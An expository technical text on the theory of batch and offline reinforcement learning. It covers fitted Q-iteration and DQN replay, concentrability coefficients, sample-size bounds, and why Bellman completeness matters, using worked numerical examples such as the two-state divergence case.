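The shortcut saves a lot of computing, because full refitting had already been slow on a few hundred Keepaway episodes, and Atari programs learn from millions of frames. DQN also discards its oldest transitions, although keeping all transitions had worked best in Keepaway.

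### What fresh data correct

DQN's buffer fills with the results of the learner's own choices, which helps the learner find its mistakes. In the earlier machine example, with γ = 0.9, repairing a good machine is worth 4.74 and running it is worth 5.26. Suppose nobody has ever repaired a good machine, and the network wrongly values that action at 6. DQN would then tend to choose the repair, and the results would enter its buffer and help correct the estimate.

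The greedy policy therefore repairs the good machine. The learner earns nothing, the machine stays good, and the batch now contains a record of this. In the next round, the target for that record is 0.9 × 6 = 5.40. In the round after, it is 4.86, which is less than the value of running the machine, so the learner goes back to running it. By then, the false 6 has also raised the estimated values of other actions, but the largest error shrinks by at least a tenth in every round. In a fixed batch without that record, nothing would correct the 6.

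If the learner underrates an action and so never takes it, new data won't correct the mistake. For example, if the network values repairing a worn machine at 1, and running it worn forever is worth 2, the greedy policy never repairs it. Learners therefore usually take some random actions. DQN began with only random actions and reduced their share to 10%. Lange and colleagues found that NFQ2.0 also learned well on the real cart without random actions, in a single run in which the cost guided it towards the goal.

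They also tested training without the correction. One of their interactive runs had reached its best policy after 134 episodes. They trained new networks from scratch on the data from those episodes, without letting the networks act. The resulting policies balanced the pole as precisely as the original, with an average error of about 1.2° in both cases. They took 76 steps to swing it up, compared with 71 for the original, a difference well within the noise.

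In another test, they gave a new network the same 134 episodes one at a time, in the original order. The final policy needed an average of 104 steps to swing the pole up and keep it there. After they let the network collect its own data, this fell to 75. They suggested that a learner may benefit from seeing its own mistakes, at least where one wrong action has large consequences and data are scarce. The evidence is weak, since each policy was tested from only five starts, but it fits this explanation. The offline networks also had an easy batch, because an earlier learner had already found the goal and filled the data with good attempts.

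### What later methods kept

Lange and colleagues place DQN in the growing-batch family, along with two later algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG and MPO. They say such methods are now part of the most popular software libraries. These algorithms still store transitions and reuse them many times, compute targets from an older copy of the network, and collect new data with the policy they are learning.

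DDPG also uses an idea that Hafner and Riedmiller had added to NFQ. When actions are continuous, finding the best next action means searching for the one with the best Q-value at every step. Hafner and Riedmiller trained a second network to supply that action, adjusting its weights in whichever direction improved the Q-value. On a simulated underwater vehicle, this controller settled within 0.003 m/s of the target speed on average, compared with 0.054 m/s for NFQ with five fixed actions.

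Practitioners now rarely start each regression with a new network. When Lange and colleagues tried this on the cart-pole task, learning was much slower, and even late in training about half the policies failed to keep the pole up reliably. But keeping the same network also caused problems. In all five of their main runs, the policies got worse after about 200 episodes, even though the batch was still growing.

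Going back for more data is also risky when the data come from people, because a bad policy in one round can drive users away and shrink the next batch. In *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that real applications never consist of a single policy update, and give dialogue systems, crop management and drug treatment as examples. In their model, if each user brings in on average less than one user for the next round, the data eventually run out. But a policy that is too cautious collects nothing new, so they recommend running several policies side by side, including a safe old one.

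Practitioners who cannot collect any more data also have no way of knowing when to stop training. Two of the three offline runs on the 134 episodes began to get worse within 400 updates, and Lange and colleagues could see this only because they kept testing the policies on the real cart.

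## How much coverage did the guarantees require, and why?

In 2003 Ernst and colleagues could guarantee a near-optimal policy only if the batch eventually contained every state-action pair infinitely often. Around the same time, Rémi Munos began to work out a condition that a finite batch could meet. The condition uses a single number, the *concentrability coefficient*, which compares how often a policy would visit each state-action pair with how often the batch contains it. Most later guarantees for fitted Q-iteration include this number in some form. The coefficient came from an effort to improve an older bound that did not involve data.

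### If every fitted value is nearly right

Suppose that in every round the fitted Q-function differs from the exact Bellman update by at most ε at every state-action pair. The greedy policy's values then end up within

2γε / (1 − γ)²

of optimal. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a short proof of this classical result, which has the same form as the guarantee for LSPI. Two effects multiply in it.

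One problem is that errors accumulate over the rounds. Each round adds an error of at most ε to γ times the error from the previous round, so the total can approach ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).

The other is that the policy acts on these inaccurate values. If every Q-value is off by at most e, the greedy policy can choose an action up to 2e worse than the best one, because the estimate may be e too low for the best action and e too high for the chosen one. The policy can repeat this mistake at every later step, losing up to 2γe/(1 − γ) after the first action. Substituting ε/(1 − γ) for e gives the bound.

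With γ = 0.99, the bound allows an error of ε to reduce the return by up to 19,800ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require every fitted value to be correct to within 0.00005.

Regression does not guarantee a small error at every state, because least squares minimises only the average squared error over the batch. Munos illustrates this with a chain of N states that pays a reward of 1 at both ends and 0 everywhere else. With 100 states, the least-squares straight line fitted to these rewards is flat at 0.02. Its root-mean-square error is 0.14, but it is off by 0.98 at the two ends. As the chain grows, the root-mean-square error keeps falling, to 0.014 with 10,000 states, but no straight line can bring the largest error below 0.5. This fit is therefore bad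 under a bound based on the largest error and good under one based on the average error.

### From the batch's average to the policy's average

Regression controls the average error over the batch. The learned policy may visit different states and actions, so the analysis has to convert a bound on that average into a bound on the average error over the states and actions the policy visits.

Let e(s, a) be the error of one fit, μ(s, a) the share of the batch's records that have state s and action a, and ν(s, a) the probability that some policy is in state s and takes action a at a particular step. Regression keeps Σ μe² small, while the policy suffers from Σ ν|e|. Three steps connect them:

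1. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (Σ ν|e|)² ≤ Σ νe².
2. Multiplying and dividing by μ changes nothing, so Σ νe² = Σ (ν/μ) · μe².
3. If the ratio ν/μ is never larger than C, this is at most C · Σ μe².

Taking square roots, the average error along the policy's path is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the batch.

Suppose the root-mean-square error on the batch is 0.01, and the policy always goes to a pair that makes up 0.1% of the records. Then C is 1,000, and the error at that pair can be as large as 0.316. It reaches that size if the fit is perfect everywhere else, since 0.001 × 0.316² ≈ 0.01². The inequality therefore cannot be tightened without knowing more about where the errors are. If the batch does not contain the pair at all, step 2 divides by zero, and a small error on the batch puts no limit on the error there.

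### Which policies count

The maximum in the Bellman update complicates the choice of ν, because the three steps apply only to averages and a maximum is not an average. Munos got around this by bounding the difference between the best next-state value under Q\* and the best under the current fit. This difference is at most Q\* minus the current fit at the optimal policy's action, and at least the same quantity at the greedy policy's action. Each bound follows a fixed policy, so errors pass through it by ordinary averaging.

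Repeating the argument for each round shows where an error from an early round affects the final result. The error matters at the state-action pairs reached by following the final policy for a while, and then either the optimal policy or the greedy policies of earlier rounds, from the most recent back to the round where the error occurred.

The learner knows none of these policies in advance. The greedy ones depend on the batch, and the optimal one is what the learner is looking for. The early analyses therefore required coverage of every policy. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple version of the definition. They call a distribution over state-action pairs *admissible* if some policy, started from the problem's usual starting states, produces it after some number of steps. The policy may change from step to step.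 The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number such that

ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

for every admissible ν and every pair (s, a). With it, the old bound holds for average errors too, at the price of a factor √C.

In the three-cell corridor, let the walker start in cell 1. For each of the six state-action pairs, some policy is certain to be there at some step. For example, moving right twice brings the walker to cell 3, where it can choose either action. The largest ν is therefore 1 for every pair, and C is 1 divided by the share of the rarest pair:

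| Batch | Share of the rarest pair | C | √C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 1/6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Random walks from cell 1 | 1/12 | 12 | 3.5 |
| One pair makes up 0.1% | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| One pair missing | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Random walkers make half of their moves in cell 1 and only a sixth in cell 3, which doubles C compared with uniform data.

The difference is much larger in the 21-room corridor. A random walker there spends less than a millionth of its time in the last room, so C is more than a million, but C is 42 if a simulator draws the 42 state-action pairs uniformly.

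C does not depend on whether a pair is useful. Suppose the missing record in the three-cell corridor is a move left from cell 2, which the best policy never makes. A table that leaves unseen pairs at zero would still give the correct policy, although C is infinite. But a regression method might value that move at 90, more than the 75 for moving right. The walker would then go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever and earn nothing. Fitted Q-iteration has no protection against this, which is why its guarantee requires full coverage. Later methods that penalize unseen actions can work with data that covers only one good policy.

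### Less demanding versions of the coefficient

Munos's first coefficient, from 2003, was stricter. It was the largest ratio, over all single transitions, between the probability of moving into a state and that state's share of the batch. With a uniform batch, it is 1, the best possible value, if every action leads to a uniformly random state. But one deterministic transition raises it to N, the number of states. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) point out in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* that when states are continuous, this condition rules out systems that are even partly deterministic, including most simple mechanical models.

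Munos's 2007 paper looks further ahead. Let c(m) be the largest ratio that any sequence of m policies can produce after m steps. The new coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios:

C₂ = (1 − γ)² · Σ m · γᵐ⁻¹ · c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights add up to one. With γ = 0.9, they are largest nine and ten steps ahead and shrink toward zero after that.

His example is a chain of N states in which a move left or right succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The starting states and the batch are both uniform. A walker that moves left in the leftmost state is certain to stay there, so the one-step coefficient is N. But a policy that always moves left concentrates probability at the end only gradually, so c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. With γ = 0.9, this makes C₂ at most 18.1 for any N. Chen and Jiang's simple C does not average over time, and it is 2N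 on this chain because all the walkers eventually reach the end.

Munos and Szepesvári extended the analysis to continuous states and finite samples. Their version of C₂ is finite as long as c(m) grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. They studied fitted value iteration with a simulator that can sample transitions from any state, which a batch learner does not have. But they also compared drawing new samples in every round with reusing one set throughout, as a batch learner must. Reuse makes the errors of different rounds depend on each other, and they had expected this might amplify the errors. They found that the effect is mild and that reuse is more efficient when γ is close to 1. The number of useful rounds grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), so dividing a fixed number of samples among the rounds would leave few for each.

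Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) did not use the simulator in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. Their learner has a single trajectory, generated by one fixed policy in a continuous state space. The trajectory must be *mixing*, which means that records far apart in time are nearly independent. Their coefficient has the same form as C₂, so the one policy must cover everything that any sequence of policies might reach.

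All these coefficients use the largest ratio anywhere, even if it occurs in a tiny part of the state space. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaced the largest ratio with the average of the squared ratio over the batch. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common states, and a policy spends 1% of its time in one of them and the rest evenly across all of them. The largest ratio is about 101, so the error can grow by a factor of about 10. The average squared ratio is about 2, which lowers that factor to about 1.4.

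They also tested a chain of 1,000 states on which the policy drifts to one end. There the largest ratio climbs to 1,000, while the root of the average squared ratio levels off near 32. From this they estimated that the error factor falls from the square root of the number of states to its fourth root. The fourth root looks too small for this case. If the whole error is in the one state where the policy ends up, the policy's error is √1,000, or about 32, times the root-mean-square error on the batch. Averaging the ratios helps when a policy visits rare states occasionally, but not when it stays in them.

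The same paper shows that errors from later rounds matter more. With γ = 0.9, an error made 20 rounds before the end has about 12% of the weight of one made in the last round. Farahmand and colleagues suggest using more samples, or a more powerful regression method, in later rounds. With a fixed batch, only the second option is available.

### How many records are enough?

Chen and Jiang turned the argument into a sample size. Fitted Q-iteration, run for enough rounds, returns a policy within ε·V_max of the optimal return with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of records n is of the order of

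C · ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε² · (1 − γ)⁴ )

V_max is the largest possible return, or the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, and ε is expressed here as a fraction of V_max. |F| is the number of functions in the function class, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The records must be independent draws from one distribution μ, and the class must contain the Bellman update of each of its members. The formula omits a constant factor that does not depend on the problem.

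The formula for n follows from the steps above. A regression over |F| candidates has a root-mean-square error of about V_max · √(ln(|F|/δ)/n). Moving from the batch's distribution to the policies' distributions multiplies this error by √C. Accumulating it over the rounds and then acting greedily multiplies it by about 1/(1 − γ)². The last step is to set the result equal to ε·V_max and solve for n.

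Take C = 6, a million candidate functions, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.1. Without the constant factor, the numbers are:

| γ | Records |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.6 million |
| 0.9 | 100 million |
| 0.99 | 1 trillion |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required data by 10,000 if the permitted loss is a fixed fraction of V_max. V_max also grows tenfold, so if the permitted loss is a fixed amount of reward, the factor is a million.

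The corridor has γ = 0.75 and needed only six records, compared with the 2.6 million in the table. The gap arises because the corridor's moves have no noise and its own table has no wrong candidates to rule out, while the bound has to hold for every problem with the same C, γ and |F|. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirements scale than for planning data collection. Doubling C doubles the records, and halving ε quadruples them. Enlarging the function class has much less effect, since going from a million candidates to a trillion multiplies the requirement by only 1.8.

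Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except ε as a constant, as people often do in neighbouring fields. Suppose we have two batches of a million records from the three-cell corridor, one with all pairs equally common and one in which a single pair makes up 0.1%. By the formula, the second batch gives about the same guarantee as 6,000 records from the first. Adding records in the same proportions would improve the second batch slowly, but a few thousand extra records of the rare pair would help a lot.

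The sampling error in the earlier bounds also shrinks more slowly with the number of samples, n. With squared errors, it shrinks only as the sixth root of n in Munos and Szepesvári's bound, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They traced part of this to the maximum over noisy averages that fitted *value* iteration has to take, and expected Q-functions to avoid it.

In *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) improved the dependence on n for problems in which a good policy almost always succeeds. They measure costs instead of rewards, scale them so that the total is between 0 and 1, and replace the squared error in each regression with the logarithmic loss that classifiers use. This loss penalises errors heavily when the target is close to 0 or 1. The main error term then shrinks with the cost of the optimal policy. If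 that cost is zero, halving the error takes about twice as much data instead of four times. C remains in the formula, so the method still needs a batch with good coverage.

### Problems that no batch can cover

No learner can succeed if the batch is missing a state-action pair, as in the plant whose log contained no repairs. But Chen and Jiang showed that C is large for some problems whatever the batch, so a large C doesn't always mean that the data were collected carelessly.

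The example is a tree. At every step the learner chooses one of A actions, each of which leads to a new state, and no two paths meet. After H steps the path ends in a leaf, where the reward is 1 or 0. The two rewards are equally likely in every leaf except one, where the probability of 1 is higher by ε.

A tree with 2 actions and 30 steps has 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion. Chen and Jiang make the rest of the problem easy. The learner knows the shape of the tree and that exactly one leaf is better. Its function class contains one Q-function for each possible position of that leaf, so ln|F| is only about 21. It can also choose the distribution of its batch. But finding the better leaf still means telling a probability of 0.6 from 0.5, which takes on the order of a hundred samples from each leaf, or on the order of 100 billion in total.

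For every leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, but no batch can give every leaf more than a billionth of the records. The coefficient C is therefore at least a billion for any batch. Because the moves are deterministic and known, a learner that explores could collect any batch it wanted, and the lower bound applies to exploring learners too.

This goes further than the result of Xiao and colleagues, which does not apply when one can draw pairs directly from a small table. Drawing pairs directly does not help here because the tree has too many states.

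A huge number of states does not always have this effect, however. Many problems that look enormous have only a few situations underneath. In Lange and Riedmiller's maze, for example, the learner sees camera images, and noise makes every image different. But suppose that only the current tile, one of 36, affects what happens next, and that the image is a random picture of that tile. Chen and Jiang proved that problems of this kind always have a batch distribution with

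C = number of hidden states × number of actions

which is 144 for a maze with 36 tiles and four moves, however many images are possible.

The proof uses a batch that mixes 36 distributions equally, one for each tile, with random actions. Each distribution comes from the policy and step at which the learner is most likely to be on that tile. No policy can then be on a tile more than 36 times as often as the batch, and the choice among four actions multiplies this bound by 4. The images don't affect the bound, because the probability of an image given the tile is the same for the policy and the batch. The theorem shows that a good batch exists, but collecting this mixture requires policies that can reach every tile.

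### Counting only the errors the regression can make

The ratio ν/μ is computed separately for each state-action pair, but most regression methods can't fit one pair well and be arbitrarily wrong at the next. Chen and Jiang therefore suggested including the function class in the definition of coverage.

Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, describe how Tengyang Xie and colleagues measured coverage with a coefficient in 2021. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the average squared error under a policy to the average squared error on the batch, over all the errors that the function class can produce. It is never larger than the density ratio and can be much smaller.

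Suppose a plant has records of running its machine at wear levels spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a policy would run it at wear 1.0. The density ratio is infinite. But if the error of the fit is always a straight line in wear, its square at 1.0 is at most 28 times its average square on the batch, so the error there is at most 5.3 times the root-mean-square error on the batch. The records at low wear constrain the value at high wear because a line has only two free parameters. The bound holds only if the errors are linear, and the records would not show, for example, that the machine breaks down at wear 0.7.

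Lin and colleagues needed this kind of coverage because their actions are entire functions, such as a map of radiation intensity for a tumour or a smooth movement of a robot arm. No density over such actions is available, so the usual ratio is undefined. They penalise policies that choose rough functions, and then ask how well the logged actions reveal the errors that matter at smooth ones. In one worked example, the learner approaches the best policy under consideration as data accumulate, even though every action these policies can choose lies some distance from all logged actions. But halving the loss takes about 23 times as many transitions, compared with four times in Chen and Jiang's formula.

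### Continuous actions and data collected in rounds

Continuous actions are also a problem. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) show in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* that they make the density ratio infinite in a very common case. A greedy policy picks one exact action in each state, say a braking force of 0.37. If the behaviour policy added Gaussian noise to its actions, the probability that it ever chose exactly 0.37 is zero. Neither more data nor wider noise changes this.

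They keep the same algorithm but change the analysis, averaging the error over a small window of actions around 0.37 rather than using the error at 0.37 alone. If the logged forces are uniform between 0 and 1 and the window extends 0.05 to either side, it contains a tenth of the data, and the ratio is 10. The bound also gains a term for how much the error can vary inside the window. A narrower window reduces this term but raises the ratio, so the best width balances the two.

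With several action dimensions, a window of the same width contains a far smaller share of the data, so the cost rises quickly. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the rates work out as follows when the errors vary at a limited speed with the action (and, in the last row, with the state):

| Setting | Loss shrinks with N transitions as | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of actions | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |
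| One continuous action variable | N^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Six continuous action variables | N^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Deterministic system, two state variables, one action variable | N^(−1/5) | 32 times |

The last row has the dimensions of the hill problem with a continuous force. In a deterministic system all paths may lead to a single state, so the analysis needs a window around the state as well as the action. Haußmann and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on the exponents in the continuous rows under these conditions. For the deterministic case, the proof assumes that the learner draws its states from a spread-out distribution, as with random restarts. The slow rates therefore come from the problem and not from fitted Q-iteration. A 2007 method by Antos, Munos and Szepesvári, which searches a restricted set of policies instead of maximising over all actions, had a rate of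 N^(−1/8) for one action variable, compared with the new rate of N^(−1/3).

Haußmann and colleagues also allow the learner to collect its own data with a policy that depends on earlier rounds, much as Riedmiller's did. The records are then no longer independent, but the Q-function that supplies the targets is already fixed when the learner collects a new transition, so the outcome is still a fair sample of the Bellman update. The argument works only if each transition is used in only one regression. A transition from an earlier round has already influenced the current Q-function, so its target is no longer a fair sample. The growing batch and DQN's replay both reuse old transitions, so the guarantee does not apply to either. The older kind of proof still works when one batch of independent records is reused in every round.

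Every round of new data must also have some minimum density across all states and actions. A simulator with random restarts can ensure this. A single long trajectory does so only if the system is noisy enough for the learner to reach every part of the state space.

### Without a discount factor

All the bounds so far contain 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. But many controllers run indefinitely, and their owners care about the average reward per step, not a discounted sum. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gave the first sample-size guarantees for average reward that hold for general function classes under a mild assumption about the system. The assumption is that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good.

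Without discounting, plain value iteration may never produce a good policy, because nothing makes old errors fade. Lee and Ryu therefore pull each new fit back towards the starting function. If that function is zero, this means multiplying the fit in round k by k/(k + 2), which is 1/3 in round 1 and 10/12 in round 10.

The loss after K rounds then has two parts. One comes from the starting guess and shrinks as 1/K. The other comes from the regression errors and grows in proportion to K, whereas the discounted bound multiplied these errors by the fixed factor 1/(1 − γ)². More rounds therefore help only if the regressions also become more accurate, which requires more data. Halving the loss takes about 64 times as many records with the basic method and about 16 times as many with a variant that also subtracts a common baseline from the values. If the data come from one long trajectory instead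 of independent draws, these factors rise to about 4,000 and 256. A coverage coefficient of the kind Munos introduced multiplies both parts of the loss, and the batch must again cover whatever any sequence of policies could reach.

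## Why is it not enough that the right answer can be represented?

The sample sizes in the previous section depend on the function class containing the Bellman update of every function in it. Ordinary regression needs much less. If its class contains the true function, the fit approaches that function as data accumulate. Fitted Q-iteration can fail even when its class contains the optimal Q-function and unlimited data cover every state and action.

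### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the standard example in 1996. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to itself. There is one action and every reward is zero, so both states are worth zero. The learner has a single weight θ and estimates the value of state 1 as θ and the value of state 2 as 2θ. Both estimates are exactly right when θ = 0.

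Suppose half the records start in each state. Every target is γ times the current value of state 2, or 2γθ, so the regression picks the new weight θ′ that minimises

(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ′ = 6γθ, or

θ′ = (6γ/5) · θ

The weight shrinks towards zero if γ is below 5/6 and grows in every round if γ is above 5/6. With γ = 0.9 the weight is multiplied by 1.08 each round, so a learner that starts at θ = 1 reaches about 2,200 after a hundred rounds. Jiang and Xie point out that the usual explanations for divergence do not apply, because the data are infinite, the regression is exact, and the class has one dimension and contains the right answer. Coverage is also good, with a concentrability coefficient of 2.

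At θ = 1 the two values are 1 and 2, and the exact Bellman update makes both 1.8. The formula cannot give the two states equal values unless both are zero, so the regression fits 1.08 and 2.16 instead. The record from state 1 raises the weight so much that the value of state 2 rises from 2 to 2.16, although state 2's own target is 1.8. The next round then computes its targets from 2.16.

The regression is not an averager, since the fitted value of state 2 is 0.4 times the target of state 1 plus 0.8 times its own, and those weights sum to 1.2. But least squares does shrink something. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* traces the instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The Bellman update shrinks the largest gap between two Q-functions, while regression shrinks the root-mean-square gap over the batch. Here are both gaps between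 the functions θ = 0 and θ = 1 during one round:

| | Largest gap | Root-mean-square gap over the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| After the regression | 2.16 | 1.71 |

Each step shrinks one measure and stretches the other, and over the whole round both grow by 8%.

Mixing the same records in different proportions can prevent this divergence. If state 1 supplies a share p of the data, the multiplier becomes 2γ(2 − p)/(4 − 3p). With γ = 0.9, it is below 1 whenever p is below a third. A policy that starts in state 1 spends one step there and the rest of its time in state 2. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, state 1 gets 10% of the weight, the multiplier is 0.924, and the values converge to zero. With uniform data, the values diverge because state 1 makes up half the records, far more than its share under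 any policy.

Capping θ at 1 stops the growth, but θ then stays at 1 and the estimated values at 1 and 2. Least-squares policy iteration solves for the fixed point directly and gets θ = 0, which is correct, but partly by luck. Suppose state 1 supplies 33% of the records and leaving it earns 0.01. The true values are then 0.01 and 0, so θ = 0 is still nearly perfect, but the direct solution is θ = 0.825, which gives values of 0.825 and 1.65. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* notes that this kind of solution can be arbitrarily wrong even when the function class nearly contains the true value function.

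### Older and newer divergences

Researchers had seen such failures before 1996. In 1995 Leemon Baird published a small problem with zero rewards whose true values a linear formula could represent exactly. Repeated small corrections still drove the formula's weights to infinity. That year Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore also showed that value iteration could produce an entirely wrong policy when a smooth regression replaced the table, even on easy problems with a known model.

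Fitted Q-iteration with interpolating grids diverged on the hill problem, even though Ernst and colleagues list linear interpolation among the methods that guarantee convergence. The guarantee is for interpolating between the targets themselves. When thousands of records lie scattered between the grid points, a regression has to choose the values at those points, and nothing keeps its weights non-negative or makes them sum to one, which probably explains the divergence.

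The dangerous combination is usually called the "deadly triad": a function that generalises across states, targets that depend on the learner's own estimates, and data from a different policy. Jiang and Xie add that training divergence is also common in deep reinforcement learning, so the problem is not limited to the two-state example.

### What every round needs

Three definitions separate the conditions that the example satisfies from the one it violates.

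*Realizability* means that the function class contains the true Q-function. This is Q\* for a learner that looks for the best policy, or the Q-function of π for one that evaluates a policy π. The two-state class is realizable.

*Bellman completeness* means that the Bellman update of every function in the class is also in the class. The two-state class is not complete, because it contains (1, 2) but not its update, (1.8, 1.8).

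The *inherent Bellman error* measures how badly a class violates completeness. Each function in the class has a Bellman update, and the inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from any of these updates to the closest function in the class. Distance is measured by the squared difference averaged over the batch. For the function (1, 2), the closest fit differs from the update by 0.72 in state 1 and by 0.36 in state 2, a root-mean-square error of 0.57. This error is proportional to θ, so it is unbounded if θ is.

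Fitted Q-iteration needs completeness because it solves a new regression problem in each round. The function it should find in round k is the Bellman update of the fit from round k − 1. If the class lacks that function, the regression has an error that more data cannot reduce, and the error enters the next round's targets. Q\* matters only at the end of the sequence. The earlier fits depend on the data and can't be known in advance, so completeness requires the class to contain the Bellman update of every function in it. In Chen and Jiang's analysis, a small inherent Bellman error causes a correspondingly small loss in the final policy's performance.

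A finite class that is complete is also realizable. Repeatedly updating any function in the class gives a sequence that stays in the class and gets strictly closer to Q\* at each step until it reaches Q\*. Because the class is finite, the sequence must reach Q\*.

### A bigger class can be worse

In ordinary regression, a more flexible class may need more data, but its best function is never further from the truth. Completeness, however, can be lost when a class grows. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the update of zero is zero. If we add all the multiples of (1, 2), the class still contains the right answer, but it is no longer complete and the iteration can diverge. If we also allow constants to be added to those multiples, the class contains every pair of values and is complete again.

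A larger neural network may not improve poor results. It can represent more functions, but it must also be able to represent their Bellman updates. Jiang and Xie give this as one reason why choosing a model is so hard in offline reinforcement learning.

A designer who can write down a finite list of candidate environments that includes the true one can build a nearly complete class. The designer computes the update of each function in the class under each candidate environment, adds the results to the class, and repeats this about 1/(1 − γ) times. With 1,000 candidates and ten repetitions, the class grows by a factor of about 10³⁰. This adds only about 69 to the natural logarithm of the size of the class, and the sample size depends on that logarithm. But the resulting class is an enormous list of functions with no structure that a regression method could use.

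### Where completeness holds

Some environments make simple classes complete. In a *linear Markov decision process*, the features φ(s, a) determine the reward and the transition probabilities linearly:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s′)

For any function f, even one outside the class, the Bellman update is then

φ(s, a)ᵀ [ w + γ · Σ ψ(s′) · max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The bracket does not depend on s or a, so the update is linear in the same features. The two-state example does not fit this pattern. Its feature is twice as large in state 2 as in state 1, so the probability of moving to state 2 would have to be twice as large as well, but it is 1 in both.

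In the other main case, the learner divides the states into groups and assigns one value per action to each group. Chen and Jiang proved that the resulting class of value functions is complete exactly when the grouping is a *bisimulation*, meaning that for each action, any two states in the same group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. For example, grouping camera images by maze tile is a bisimulation if only the tile and the action affect what happens next.

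When a tree's leaves group state-action pairs in a fixed way, the tree is an averager, so fitted Q-iteration converges. If Q\* is also constant within each group, the iteration converges to Q\* when every state-action pair has enough data. Realizability is therefore enough for fixed groups, but few people know the right groups in advance.

### Searching for a consistent function directly

Because the trouble comes from the sequence of regressions, a learner might instead use *Bellman residual minimization*, which searches the function class for the f closest to its own Bellman update. This objective makes sense for evaluating a policy, because the error in the estimated return equals the average difference between f and its update at the state-action pairs the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ.

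But this is the direct search that gave 73.8 instead of the correct 70.6 on the corridor's slippery floor, because it also minimised the noise in its own targets. Baird's remedy requires a second, independent next state for each transition, which a log almost never has.

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos found a way to manage with one next state per record. They estimate the noise and subtract it. For each candidate f, a second function g tries to predict f's targets from the state and action. Whatever error remains after the best possible prediction must be noise. The score of f is therefore

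(average squared error of f on its own targets) − (average squared error of the best g on the same targets)

and the learner picks the f with the lowest score. For the slippery floor the numbers are:

| Value of moving right from cell 2 | Squared error of f | Squared error of the best g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.8 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 7.4 |
| 70.6 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 0 |

The correct value has the larger raw error, but all of it is noise.

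This works only if g can represent the Bellman update of every candidate f. If g comes from the same class as f, that requirement is Bellman completeness again. In the two-state example nothing is random, so there is no noise to subtract and the score at θ = 1 should be 0.34. But a g that must be a multiple of (1, 2) cannot fit the flat targets, and its misfit of 0.324 is subtracted as if it were noise, which leaves a score of 0.016. The lowest score is still at θ = 0, but a difference this small is easy to miss with a finite batch.

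With this remedy, the class for f needs only realizability, and the designer can enlarge the class for g without violating the assumptions, though a larger class needs more data. Chen and Jiang also showed that when both functions come from the same class and the lowest score is zero, the f that achieves it is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration. If the lowest score is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and oscillates. The search is harder to carry out, though, because every change in f changes the best g. With linear functions, the problem has a closed-form solution, the same one that the evaluation step of LSPI computes. Jiang and Xie are less sure that it is tractable with neural networks.

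### Was the extra assumption necessary?

These results show that certain algorithms fail without completeness, but a better algorithm might succeed. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and realizability alone are not enough for any algorithm whose only information about states is the values its candidate functions assign to them.

Chen and Jiang (2019) could not prove that realizability alone is insufficient, and they explained why the obvious proofs would fail. The standard method builds a very large family of possible environments and shows that the data cannot distinguish them. But a learner that knows the family can compute each member's optimal Q-function, and the Bellman update of each of these functions under every other member. These two sets of functions satisfy all the conditions of the two-function method, so the learner succeeds with a reasonable amount of data.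 A counterexample would also need a very large number of states. If two states look identical to every candidate function, realizability implies that their optimal values are the same, and the learner can safely merge them.

Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang published a positive result in 2021. Their algorithm runs a tournament between candidate functions. For every two candidates, it groups state-action pairs so that both functions are nearly constant within each group. Learning with fixed groups requires only realizability, which holds approximately if one of the two candidates is Q\*. However, the algorithm needs strong data coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) describes their data assumption as even stronger than coverage of all policies. Like Munos's first coefficient from 2003, this assumption limits the ratio for every transition.

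Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved in 2020 that estimating a policy's value from a batch can require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever method is used. This can happen even when the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features and the batch covers all directions of the feature space.

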